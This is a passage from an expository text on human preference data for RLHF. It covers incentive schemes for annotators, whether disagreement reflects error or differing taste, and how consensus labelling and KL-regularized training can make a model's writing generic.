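In the problem about Anne, suppose the 80% who choose "cannot be determined" expect 90% of people to agree with them. The 20% who answer "yes" see why the problem misleads people, and correctly expect 80% to choose "cannot be determined". The average prediction for "cannot be determined" is then 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 80% = 88%, which leaves 12% for "yes". Since 20% actually answer "yes", it is the surprisingly popular answer, and it is correct.

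Prelec had earlier used the same idea to pay people for honest answers, in a method called the Bayesian truth serum. Each answer earns

score = ln(actual share / geometric mean of predicted shares)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the geometric mean is an average that multiplies the predictions together instead of adding them. People also earn points for accurate predictions. In the example, the scores reverse the incentive to match others:

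| Answer | Actual share | Average predicted share | Average pay at $1 per match | Truth serum score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot be determined | 80% | 88% | $0.80 | −0.09 |
| Yes | 20% | 12% | $0.20 | +0.55 |

Prelec and colleagues tested the surprisingly popular rule on 490 questions about US state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting overall. It made 48% fewer on state capitals, where many people wrongly assume that a state's most famous city is its capital, but only 14% fewer on general knowledge. On the general knowledge questions, people mostly predicted that others' answers would split fairly evenly, so the rule had little chance to overturn the majority.

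The art questions show that a majority vote among professionals can be less accurate than a single professional. When a work was worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of recognizing that it was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. Professionals know that expensive works are rare, so most guess low when they are unsure, and a vote counts this shared knowledge once for each person.

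The rule is hard to apply to preference data because it needs many annotators per item and a prediction from each, whereas most of InstructGPT's comparisons had only one annotator. Predictions are even harder to collect for rankings, since nine responses have 362,880 possible orders. Hosseini, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*, simplify the task by asking people to predict only the most common top choice or the most common ranking. In their experiment with 720 people, this was enough to beat ordinary voting methods on questions about geography, films and art.

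The rule also needs an informed minority. If no annotator notices a factual error in a confident response, their predictions won't reflect it. And the rule assumes that a right answer exists. If 60% of annotators prefer the couplets but on average they predict that 70% will, the other poem would win under the rule with 40% of the votes, merely because people overestimated the popularity of rhyme. The truth serum works better for questions of taste, because it can reward honest opinions without choosing a winner.

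Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, designed a payment specifically for comparisons that requires no predictions. Suppose an annotator compares the couplets with the looser poem, listed in that order. One colleague compares a haiku with the looser poem, and another compares the haiku with the couplets, with the haiku listed first both times. The annotator's payment is

payment = 2 × (match with the colleague who judged the looser poem − match with the colleague who judged the couplets)

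A match counts as 1 if both people chose the poem in the same position on their lists, and 0 otherwise. An annotator who prefers the couplets should expect the haiku to have a better chance against the looser poem than against the couplets. If those chances are 60% and 40%, then on average choosing the couplets earns 0.4 and choosing the looser poem loses 0.4. If everybody chooses the first poem without reading, everybody earns zero.

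The scheme works only if annotators treat their own preference as a clue to what others will prefer. Like the Bradley-Terry formula, it assumes a single underlying ranking with random variation around it. Someone who prefers the looser poem but knows that most people like couplets would earn more by choosing the couplets, so the payment gives people who know their taste is unusual a reason to misreport it.

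Payments like these also assume that annotators care only about their average score. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and Xu (2025) point out that honesty may not be the best strategy for someone whose benefit is not proportional to the score. This could apply to an annotator who loses the job for scoring below a threshold and gains nothing from scoring far above it. They found that no existing method avoids this problem without strong assumptions, and they propose one that does for questions with two possible answers.

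### Independent work, hidden tests and private checks

Defenders of agreement can reply that most of these problems come from misusing it. Coordination violates Artstein's requirement that annotators work independently, and a developer can reduce it by keeping annotators apart and giving them different items. These steps do not reduce a shared bias towards confident answers, since people who never meet can have the same bias.

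Hidden test items with known answers address that problem better. A developer can mix pairs with a clear winner into ordinary work and score annotators on those pairs instead of on agreement. An annotator who guesses has less than a 1% chance of getting at least 16 of 20 such pairs right. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) studies such items as an incentive for careful work, but acknowledges that preference annotators are hard to assess because there are no true answers. *Users as Annotators* (2025) offers a substitute for known answers. Users see responses from two models, one known to be better, and those who tend to prefer the better model's responses are given more weight. This is inexpensive, but the weaker model will sometimes write the better response.

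Easy test items mainly catch inattention. Hosking and colleagues included responses to the wrong prompt as a check, and crowdworkers correctly rated them lower more than 97% of the time. But workers from the same site still missed factual errors in assertive responses. A better test would pair a confident response that contains an error with a cautious, correct one. Even with such a test, good incentives can't give annotators more time or skill. Wen and colleagues paid their students up to $9 for a correct judgement and as little as $1 for a wrong one, and the trained model still misled them.

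Developers can also measure agreement without paying annotators for agreeing. Miroyan and colleagues had three experts judge 100 of their users' comparisons. Excluding ties, the experts matched the users 68% of the time, compared with 50% for random votes. The researchers used this to check that users were not voting at random, and did not treat the users' choices as objectively correct. The users gained nothing by matching the experts, so they had no reason to guess what the experts would say.

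## Whether disagreement is error or a difference in preference

The 73% agreement reported for InstructGPT could mean that annotators share preferences but each makes a mistake in 16% of comparisons. It could also mean that they make no mistakes and their preferences split 84 to 16 on every comparison. A developer would want to remove minority answers that are mistakes, but might want to keep those that are sincere.

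Collecting more votes does not show whether disagreement is error or a difference in preference, because the votes would split about 84 to 16 in either case. Infinity-Chat, a dataset of open-ended prompts, has 25 annotators per item, which makes it possible to estimate each split precisely but not to determine its cause. Forced choices make the problem worse, because some of the apparent disagreement may come from people who had no preference but had to pick a winner (*What Does Disagreement Mean?*, 2026).

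### Asking the same person twice

Suppose an annotator judges the same pair again after forgetting the first answer. If the 16% are random slips, the second answer will match the first only 73% of the time. If they are settled preferences, it will match every time. For cases in between, let P be the agreement between different people, S the agreement of people with their own earlier answers, and q the share who really prefer the more popular response. Then

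(2P − 1) / (2S − 1) = (2q − 1)²

This assumes that every pair has the same split and that slips are independent and equally common. If P is 0.73 and S is 0.82, each answer would have a 10% chance of being a slip and q would be about 0.92, meaning that people's actual preferences divide about 92 to 8.

Few preference datasets include repeated judgments by the same person. One exception is *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), in which people compared two answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, one that drew on personal memories and one that did not. Ten participants returned three days later and judged the same pairs with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The rate was 74% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better".

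If annotators slipped on 20% of comparisons, they would agree with their own earlier choices 68% of the time, and people with the same preferences would agree with each other just as often. Slips alone could therefore explain most of the disagreement in early RLHF data. But the self-agreement figure comes from only 75 comparisons, and its 95% interval, about 57% to 79%, is too wide to confirm this. An annotator who finds two responses about equally good may also choose differently on different days without being careless.

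In Dsouza and Kovatchev's study, students who both compared and rated responses often disagreed with themselves too. A student's comparison and ratings favoured the same response, or both showed a tie, 60% of the time (weighted kappa 0.50). Two students who compared the same responses directly agreed 59% of the time (kappa 0.40). Switching from comparing to rating therefore changed the answers nearly as much as switching students did.

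The students also disagreed most on different items in different formats, with an overlap of only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Fixed differences in taste should divide people over the same items in every format. However, each item had only two annotators, so chance strongly affected which ones looked contested.

Another way to check annotators is to compare their answers with their own earlier ones instead of with other people's. *How Humans Help LLMs* compares this self-check with a check against an expert and finds the self-check more informative in many cases, especially when pairs divided people almost evenly. Whether an annotator agrees with an expert on such a pair is weak evidence of whether the annotator was careful.

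*RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a benchmark for robots' social behaviour, repeats 20 of its 1,800 scenarios and gives more weight to participants whose answers are stable. Unlike Dawid-Skene, this method does not penalize someone with unusual but settled preferences. With only 20 repeated preference pairs, though, an annotator whose true self-agreement is 73% could easily score anywhere from 55% to 90%. Stable answers are also not necessarily good, because someone who always picks the longer response would be perfectly consistent.

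### Patterns, reasons and groups

A person's answers to different pairs can also reveal a preference. Suppose a haiku is added to the two goldfish poems. Half the annotators rank the couplets first, the looser poem second and the haiku third, and the other half rank them in reverse. The votes on each pair split evenly, as if everyone had tossed a coin. But anyone who picks the couplets over the looser poem will also pick the looser poem over the haiku, which coin-tossers would do only half the time.

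Anonymous votes on separate pairs do not show this pattern. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states the general result that when annotators differ, pairwise choices alone cannot identify the mix of preferences among them, and rankings of three or more responses are necessary. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) likewise reports an argument that groups with different preferences can be impossible to separate without richer feedback. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) concludes that a developer cannot learn the best overall behaviour for such a population from anonymous data. Liu and colleagues treat it as an open question under what conditions sparse, conflicting comparisons would be enough. Developers could at least publish an anonymous ID for each annotator, which HelpSteer2 lacks.

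Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a way to look for stable differences. In their model, the label that annotator i believes is right for item j has two parts:

μ_ij = μ_j + δ_ij

Here μ_j is the shared interpretation of the item and δ_ij is the annotator's own stable departure from it. The label the annotator gives also depends on the item's difficulty and on the annotator's general habits and momentary lapses. Separating momentary lapses from stable departures requires repeated judgements.

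They applied the model to VariErr, a dataset of 500 sentence pairs. Four annotators labelled whether one sentence in each pair follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither, and wrote a reason for each label. Two months later, the same annotators reviewed all the labels and reasons without knowing who had written them.

*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) reports that one of the four annotators chose "neutral" most often, another chose "contradiction" most often, and kappa between any two was only 0.31 to 0.41. Yet Chew and colleagues' model gives a typical label and reason about a 90% chance of acceptance at review, and implies that a typical annotator rejected only about 7% of their own labels. Many disagreements therefore seem to involve labels that the other annotators could accept but had not chosen.

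Chew and colleagues conclude that individual interpretations describe VariErr better than a single truth does, but their estimates support this less clearly. The variance was 1.16 for reviewer strictness, 0.94 for item difficulty, and 0.23 for specific annotator-reviewer pairs. The variance for pairs is the best sign that some people interpret sentences alike, and by Chew and colleagues' own criterion it should be much larger than the variance for items. They describe the method as evidence of differing interpretations, not proof, since two people may also agree because they use the same shortcut or had the same training.

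Written reasons can separate a mistake from an unusual opinion. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on how researchers have viewed disagreement, defines an annotation error as a label given for an invalid reason, such as carelessness or misunderstood instructions. An annotator who prefers the looser goldfish poem "because the joke works" has given a valid reason, while one who says it rhymes better has probably mixed up the poems. However, reasons take longer to collect than labels alone, and annotators can invent a plausible one for a careless click.

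When annotators' answers vary with their backgrounds, the disagreement is harder to explain as random slips. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, 2025) uses annotators' backgrounds to remove noisy answers while keeping systematic disagreements. On synthetic data with known answers, this worked better than traditional ways of combining labels. But people with the same background also differ. *Who and What?* (2026) found that individual reactions to particular items explained more of the variation in labels than annotators' characteristics alone did. A method that keeps only differences between groups could therefore discard much of people's individual taste.

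### Disagreement as information

Before RLHF existed, researchers had begun to argue that disagreement carries information. In *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), Aroyo and Welty criticized the assumption that each item has one correct label. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) summarizes them as arguing that disagreement often reflects real ambiguity in the item rather than annotator error. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski later found that disagreement about whether one sentence follows from another persisted as they collected more judgements, and concluded that noise could not fully explain it. Persistence alone does not rule out error, though, because adding more annotators who each make mistakes 16% of the time does not reduce the share of wrong answers.

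Plank gave the idea its current name in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022). Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the different views cannot all be right. Variation may come from ambiguity, an annotator's uncertainty, genuine disagreement or several correct options. The paper's premise is that people usually give their best judgement. This is reasonable for trained annotators who have time to read, but it may not hold for crowdworkers paid by the item.

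Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, accept that disagreement on subjective tasks can be valuable, but reject the argument that every answer should be kept because all are equally valid. People misread instructions and lose concentration on subjective tasks too. Kraus and Kroll recommend clear instructions, practice rounds, short sessions and a small pilot study in which researchers examine the disagreements. If clarifying the task removes a disagreement, it probably did not reflect a difference in taste. Attributing disagreement to error should require as much evidence as attributing it to preference, since a developer who discards contested pairs as noise is also making an assumption.

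### Why annotators disagree about chatbot responses

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed case that most disagreement in preference data is not error. They studied the individual annotators' judgements behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2. For HelpSteer2, they inferred each annotator's preference from the difference between their ratings of the two responses, and included the high-disagreement samples that Nvidia had removed.

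They called a pair contested if annotators favoured different responses and at least one preference was strong. Agreement was low in both datasets:

| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted kappa | 0.268 | 0.389 |
| Contested pairs | 39% | 24% |
| Contested pairs with strong preferences on both sides, as a share of all pairs | 11% | 15% |

These figures do not reveal the cause. If MultiPref's four annotators per pair shared every preference but each slipped 16% of the time, at least one would dissent on about 50% of pairs. To look for causes, Zhang and colleagues read 100 contested pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories. Three of them then independently categorized 50 more pairs from each. A pair could have several causes, so the columns below add up to more than 100%:

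| Cause of disagreement | How the responses differ | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | They fit different valid readings of the prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | Amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Use of paragraphs, lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Style of creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much they expect the reader to know | 10% | 10% |
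| Safety | Whether they treat the request as unsafe | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether they treat the task as possible for the model | 4% | 4% |
| Comply or refuse | One answers and the other declines | 5% | 4% |
| Two refusals | Both decline, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False statements, broken output and other mistakes | 14% | 24% |

Many of the examples involve plausible differences in taste. One response to a question about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift was 356 words long, and the other was 53. Both responses to a request for a refried beans recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky" were nonsense verse. Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual preferences, not annotator errors, cause most disagreements, and that factors such as verbosity, complexity and unclear prompts influence more than 75% of them.

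That conclusion goes further than the coding supports. The researchers assigned the causes themselves, without asking the annotators, and agreed only moderately about them, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. More importantly, the "errors" category covers mistakes in the responses, and no category covers an annotator who skimmed or misclicked. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* cites the work as showing that fewer than 25% of disagreements are pure annotation error, but the categories don't measure such error. Attributing a disagreement to length doesn't show whether an annotator disliked the long answer or did not read it. Applying the same categories to pairs on which annotators agreed would be a useful test. If those pairs differed in length just as often, length would explain little of the disagreement.

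Even so, the coding is good evidence that contested pairs often lack an obvious right answer. It also shows that no single remedy would work. A developer could clarify an underspecified prompt or set a policy on refusals, but neither would resolve a disagreement over which "Jabberwocky" recipe is funnier.

### How reward models score contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues next tested whether reward models give contested pairs closer scores than agreed ones. They trained reward models from Llama 3 8B on each dataset and tested them on 500 pairs that they had held back. For a reward model trained to predict HelpSteer2's combined helpfulness ratings, the average gaps between the two responses' scores were:

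| Type of pair | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Annotators agreed on a winner | 1.57 |
| Contested | 1.22 |
| Contested, with strong preferences on both sides | 1.34 |
| Annotators agreed on a tie | 0.86 |

Zhang and colleagues describe the gaps on contested pairs as similar to those on agreed pairs. The gaps on contested pairs are somewhat smaller, but still much larger than those on ties. The pairs that divided people most have a larger gap than contested pairs in general.

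On MultiPref, training Bradley-Terry reward models on every annotator's answer instead of the majority label made them less confident in general, but no better at recognizing contested pairs. The average predicted probability of the favoured response fell from 0.79 to 0.67 on agreed pairs, and from 0.66 to 0.58 on ties. Using the gap between the two responses' scores to identify strongly contested pairs gave results between 0.44 and 0.49 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5. Reward models that predict a range of scores for each response did better.

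AI judges had a similar problem, often naming a winner even when annotators disagreed. On MultiPref, an AI judge named a winner for 74% of contested pairs and 73% of agreed ones, and on HelpSteer2 for 57% and 65%. When one response in a contested pair answered and the other refused, the AI judge preferred the answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%.

Whether such decisiveness is a fault depends on why the annotators disagreed. If the outvoted annotators had missed a factual error, the developer would want a large gap in favour of the correct response. If they had good reasons to prefer the short answer about necklaces, the same gap would train the language model to ignore them.

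### Answers without a settled preference

Both explanations assume that annotators have preferences to report. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that they often don't have any. It draws on survey research from the 1960s, which found that people asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Later psychologists found that people often construct a preference when asked for one, using whatever seems relevant at the time.

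Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four kinds of answer. Some people have no opinion but answer anyway. Some construct a preference on the spot, and others misread the task or the scale. The rest report a genuine preference, which should stay the same over time and when the wording changes. Repeating questions cannot catch every problem. If one annotator always took "helpful" to mean informative and another always took it to mean comforting, both would answer consistently but judge different things.

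One paper reanalysed two datasets to look for unstable answers. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms, 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The paper counted scores as inconsistent if one person's ratings of very similar items differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 20% of the pairs of similar items in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms had inconsistent scores. The PRISM figure depends heavily on which pairs are included, and is 55% in a broader analysis in the paper's appendix.

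The clearest cases were 44 in PRISM in which a person had scored the same response to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. One annotator gave a polite reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the cases by hand:

| Interpretation | Cases | Average difference in score |
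|---|---|---|
| No real opinion | 25 (57%) | 36.5 |
| Preference constructed on the spot | 14 (32%) | 33.1 |
| Misread task or scale | 4 (9%) | 31.0 |
| Genuine but unsettled view | 1 (2%) | 22.0 |

These shares do not measure how common each kind is in ordinary data, because the sample included only inconsistent scores. The researchers also cannot observe what an annotator was thinking. They put all 18 cases about greetings and similar content in the first group, reasoning that nobody could have a real preference about them. The close match between content and category therefore results largely from how they sorted the cases.

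PluriHarms examined seven pairs of similar prompts and judged that three of the pairs made the same request in different words. On those three, 71% of people's ratings differed by 15 points or less between the two wordings, and 17% differed by more than 30. One annotator rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in the other. The average rating for that request also fell from 80 to 65, so the wording influenced the group as a whole. Adding annotators would not remove this effect, because it pushes people in the same direction.

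### What happens without the inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the most inconsistent annotators changes the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts and shifts average ratings by 13.2 points. Both figures need explaining, starting with what "inconsistent" means here. For this part, the researchers did not use repeated questions. They grouped prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated

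inconsistency = variance of a person's ratings within a theme / variance expected if the prompts were grouped at random

A person who thinks some privacy questions are harmless and others are dangerous would have a high ratio without changing their mind. Most annotators had average ratios below 1, which suggests their ratings followed some pattern.

Annotators with below-median ratios rated prompts as 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than those with above-median ratios. Removing either half of the annotators would shift the overall average by only about half as much, or 6.6 points.

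To get majority labels, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and took a vote on whether each prompt scored above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the label for 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. The choice of annotators therefore matters with such small panels, but this does not show that the removed annotators lacked real opinions. They may have been more tolerant or have made finer distinctions. Ghafouri and colleagues say it remains an open question whether filtering this way would improve reward models.

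They also accept that unstable answers can be informative. An annotator who chooses response A in 75% of contexts would make the same choice twice only 62.5% of the time, but may still have a weak but real preference for A. The answers to discard are those that reflect no preference or depend on something irrelevant, such as which response came first.

These findings are compatible with those of Zhang and colleagues. The length of the necklace answers may well have divided the annotators, but the same person may care about length one day and not the next. Asking MultiPref's annotators to judge the contested pairs again would show how many still held the same preference.

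### Which explanation suits which task

Kraus and Kroll use a scale from content analysis to sort tasks by how much they depend on the annotator. One end of the scale covers features anyone can observe, such as how often a name appears in a document, where disagreement is almost always error. The middle covers patterns that guidelines can define but that leave some unclear cases, such as what an image shows. The other end covers judgements that draw on people's own beliefs and experience, such as whether a remark is sexist.

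They warn against forcing the last kind of task to look like the first. In one case they retell, researchers classifying violence on television aimed for high agreement and ended up putting *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have agreed with.

Error best explains disagreement about factual claims that an annotator could have checked, such as the product of 17 and 24. For poems, length and format, differences in preference are a better starting point, because careful readers can reasonably choose either response. Annotators seem most likely to have no settled preference when comparing greetings or nearly identical responses, where they have little to base a choice on. Disagreement about harm and politics is the hardest to interpret, because people hold strong and differing views on these topics, but the PluriHarms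 results suggest that wording can change their answers too.

A single preference pair can combine a question that has a correct answer with one that depends on preference. If a prompt asks for an eight-line poem and one response has ten lines, annotators may disagree because some did not count the lines or because some cared more about the writing. Asking annotators separately whether each response followed the instructions and which one they preferred would distinguish these two causes.

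When the cause of disagreement is unclear, a project can usually afford to ask annotators some questions twice. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a project with 10,000 judgements at $0.50 each. Repeating 5% of them would add $250 to a budget of $5,000. With those 500 repeats, the project could estimate the annotators' overall self-agreement to within about four percentage points. That is precise enough to tell whether it is closer to the 73% expected from slips alone or the 100% expected from settled preferences.

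## How consensus labelling could favour generic writing

If annotators often disagree because their tastes differ, labelling that seeks consensus could change what a language model writes. The usual worry is that its stories, poems and advice will become generic. Three mechanisms, which people often confuse, could cause this. Annotators may share a taste for familiar text, training may exaggerate whatever most annotators prefer, and developers who select for agreement may remove the judgements of people who prefer something else.

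Generic writing can be predictable, repetitive or both. A poem is predictable if it resembles many other poems, while a model is repetitive if it writes nearly the same poem each time. Researchers call it mode collapse when a model's outputs concentrate on a few likely answers. A model that always wrote the same very strange poem would be repetitive, but few people would call the poem generic.

### A shared taste for the familiar

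In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose that annotators tend to prefer familiar, predictable text when choosing between texts that are otherwise equally good. They call this typicality bias. The idea comes from findings in psychology that people like things more after repeated exposure and tend to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better.

As a measure of familiarity, they use the probability that a base model gives to a response. A base model has learned only to predict text, so it gives higher probabilities to the kinds of text it has seen most. Their formula for the reward model's score is

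r(y) = q(y) + α log π₀(y)

Here r(y) is the score of response y, q(y) is its true quality, π₀(y) is its probability under the base model, and α is the strength of the bias. The paper also includes a noise term, which cancels out later. If α is zero, annotators reward only quality.

RLHF then looks for the model that maximizes

average score − β × distance from the starting model

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The number β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a large β the model hardly changes, and with a small β it pursues high scores more freely. The best possible solution has a known form:

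π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the probabilities still have to be rescaled to add up to 1. Putting the biased score into this formula adds a factor of exp(α log π₀(y)/β), which is the same as π₀(y) raised to the power α/β. The result is

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(q(y)/β)

Training therefore raises the base probabilities to a power greater than 1 whenever α is positive. Suppose a base model tells three equally funny jokes about coffee with probabilities 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. If α equals β, the exponent is 2. The squared probabilities are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. Dividing each by their total of 0.38 gives about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. With an exponent of 5, the most common joke would have a probability of 0.92.

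The account predicts a drift towards answers that are already likely under the base model. The drift should be strongest where many answers are about equally good, because labellers then have little difference in quality to judge by. When the question is 17 times 24, 408 is correct and 398 is wrong, and that difference should outweigh any difference in familiarity. The derivation simplifies by using the base model as the starting point for RLHF, whereas developers usually start from a model already trained on example answers.

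### The HelpSteer test

Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in real judgements using 6,874 pairs of responses from the original HelpSteer dataset. Both responses in a pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The response to which a base model assigned a higher probability also tended to receive the higher helpfulness rating. The estimated α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, with standard errors of about 0.07.

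The appendix to *Verbalized Sampling* reports that when two responses differed in likelihood by one standard deviation, annotators had about a 59% chance of favouring the more likely one (odds of between 1.42 and 1.47 to 1). An analysis of 28,283 pairs that adjusted for correctness instead of matching on it gave a slightly lower α of 0.46 to 0.49.

The main objection is that likelihood may track real merits other than correctness, since a correct response can still ramble. *HelpSteer* itself used a base model's predictions to measure coherence, on the assumption that more predictable text is more coherent. Zhang and colleagues treat essentially the same quantity as a measure of familiarity. HelpSteer's annotators also rated coherence separately, and those ratings had a correlation of 0.63 with helpfulness. If coherent responses are both more likely and more helpful, α would be positive even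 if annotators had no preference for familiar text. A better test would also match the pairs on coherence.

Older evidence partly supports the objection. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020), crowdworkers generally gave more likely responses higher ratings, up to a point. Ratings then fell, so the most likely responses were not the highest rated.

Length could also explain some of the result. The test used the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word). Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) warn in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* that such averages can make short texts look unpredictable, because the first few tokens are hard to predict and a short text has few others to offset them. Putting the prompt before the text reduces the problem. The HelpSteer analysis adjusted for correctness but not length, and HelpSteer's annotators rated longer responses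 as slightly more helpful.

The estimates of α also can't go directly into the exponent, because they use an average per token and the exponent applies to the probability of a whole response. With β at 0.1, putting in an α of 0.57 directly would give an exponent of 6.7. For responses of 100 tokens, roughly the average in HelpSteer, the correct exponent is 1 + 0.57/(100 × 0.1), or about 1.06. The probabilities of the three jokes would then barely change, to 0.51, 0.30 and 0.19. But long responses can differ far more in total probability than those jokes do. If one response were one standard deviation more typical than another of the same length, its relative probability would still rise by a factor of 1.42¹⁰, or about 33.

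The test is weak evidence about creative writing, since many HelpSteer prompts ask for summaries, rewriting or the extraction of facts from a document. Nik Khah and Bahreini studied stories, but with AI judges instead of people. They followed two families of small language models through training and asked each version which of two stories was better. After training, no judge's estimated preference for the more predictable story had grown by even one percentage point, although the data could not rule out growth of about five points for the pairs that differed most. The models' own stories did become more predictable, but nearly all of that change, as measured by an unrelated model, appeared when they learned from example answers, before they learned from preferences. Typicality bias in preference data is therefore unlikely to fully explain the change in those models.

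### Amplification of majorities

Training can also narrow a model's writing when annotators have no taste for the familiar. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer a safe poem about the goldfish and 40% prefer a bold one. To reproduce that split, the Bradley-Terry formula needs a score gap of log(0.60/0.40) = log(1.5), or about 0.41. In the optimal model, the two poems then have the ratio

P(safe) / P(bold) = starting ratio × 1.5^(1/β)

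If the starting model writes both poems equally often and β is 0.1, the optimized model writes the safe poem about 58 times (1.5¹⁰) as often as the other, or about 98% of the time. Nobody discarded a vote, and the reward model recorded the 60–40 split accurately, so the exaggeration comes entirely from the last stage of training.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove the general result for both RLHF and DPO. They put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1, which raises the annotators' shares to somewhere between the 10th and the 100th power. With equal starting probabilities, the optimal model would write the safe poem this often:

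| Annotators who prefer the safe poem | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

An exact tie leaves the starting probabilities unchanged, but a tiny lead can remove almost all variety. A small error in the reward model has the same effect. When β is 0.1, scoring one of two equally popular poems 0.1 too high makes it 2.7 times as likely as the other.

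A β of 1 would match the annotators' preferences exactly, including their mistakes. If 90% of annotators picked the right answer to a sum, a model that started with equal probabilities would still give the wrong one 10% of the time. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that amplification can help when disagreement is only random error, because it then works like a majority vote. The same β that removes wrong answers to sums can therefore also remove bold poems. Amplification can also make a model worse at maths. In the paper's geometry example, 60% of the preferred solutions use one technique and 40% use another, so a model that always tries the more popular technique will keep failing on a problem that needs the other.

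Neither better training nor more data would solve the problem. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out that with no penalty, a 51–49 split would lead the model to give only the majority's response. According to *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, the target is usually concentrated when the penalty is weak, so a model can collapse by doing what the objective specifies. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, note that effects of this kind persist however many preferences a developer collects. However, real models may stop short of the optimum, and a reward model has to distinguish safe poems from bold ones before training can amplify the difference, so the 98% figure is best read as the result training moves toward, not as a forecast for a particular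 model.

Amplification should make a model's writing more repetitive, but it would make the writing bland only if most annotators favoured bland responses. If 60% of annotators preferred the bold poem, the model would write that one 98% of the time. Annotators might favour bland writing because of typicality bias, the tendency to prefer familiar text. At a β of 0.1, a response that wins 59% of comparisons because it is more familiar would appear 97% of the time, if the starting model wrote both responses equally often.

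Consensus labelling could also favour generic writing because such writing can be a compromise between different tastes. Suppose a third of annotators love funny poems, a third love sad ones and a third love strange ones, and a plain poem is everyone's second choice. When the plain poem is compared with the funny one, only the people who love funny poems vote against it, so it wins two votes to one. It beats the sad and strange poems by the same margin, while those three tie with one another. A model trained on these comparisons, starting from equal probabilities with β at 0.1, would write the plain poem 99.7% of the time, even though no annotator likes familiar text for its own sake.

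### Selection for agreement

In consensus-seeking labelling, developers also remove contested pairs, or remove annotators who often disagree with others. This is likely to make writing more generic, because a bold poem is more likely than a safe one to divide readers. Removing contested pairs would therefore remove much of the direct evidence about bold poems.

The effect on the trained model depends on how the filter works. Suppose three annotators judge each of many pairs containing a safe and a bold poem, and the developer keeps only the unanimous pairs. All three choose the safe poem in 0.6³ = 21.6% of pairs and the bold one in 0.4³ = 6.4%. Among the pairs that remain, the safe poem wins 77% of the time instead of 60%. The minority has not vanished, but it looks much smaller:

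| Labels used for training | Safe poem wins | Bold poem's share of the model's output at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per pair | 60% | 1.7% |
| Majority of three votes | 65% | 0.2% |
| Majority of five votes | 68% | 0.05% |
| Unanimous votes of three only | 77% | 0.0005% |

If three annotators judge each comparison and only unanimous votes are kept, the odds of one response being preferred over the other are cubed. This triples every gap between scores, which affects the optimal model in the same way as dividing β by three. Consensus labelling therefore strengthens amplification, although at common values of β the model's output may already have little variety.

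With many more votes per pair, the same kind of filter could have the opposite effect. If 25 people judged each pair, almost none of the 60–40 comparisons would come close to unanimity, and the developer would drop nearly all of them. The reward model would then have to score the safe and bold poems by how they compared with other poems. If 90% of annotators preferred the safe poem to a clumsy one, and 90% preferred the bold poem to the same clumsy one, the safe and bold poems would receive equal scores. The optimized model would then write them equally often, whereas without the filter it would have written the safe one 98% of the time.

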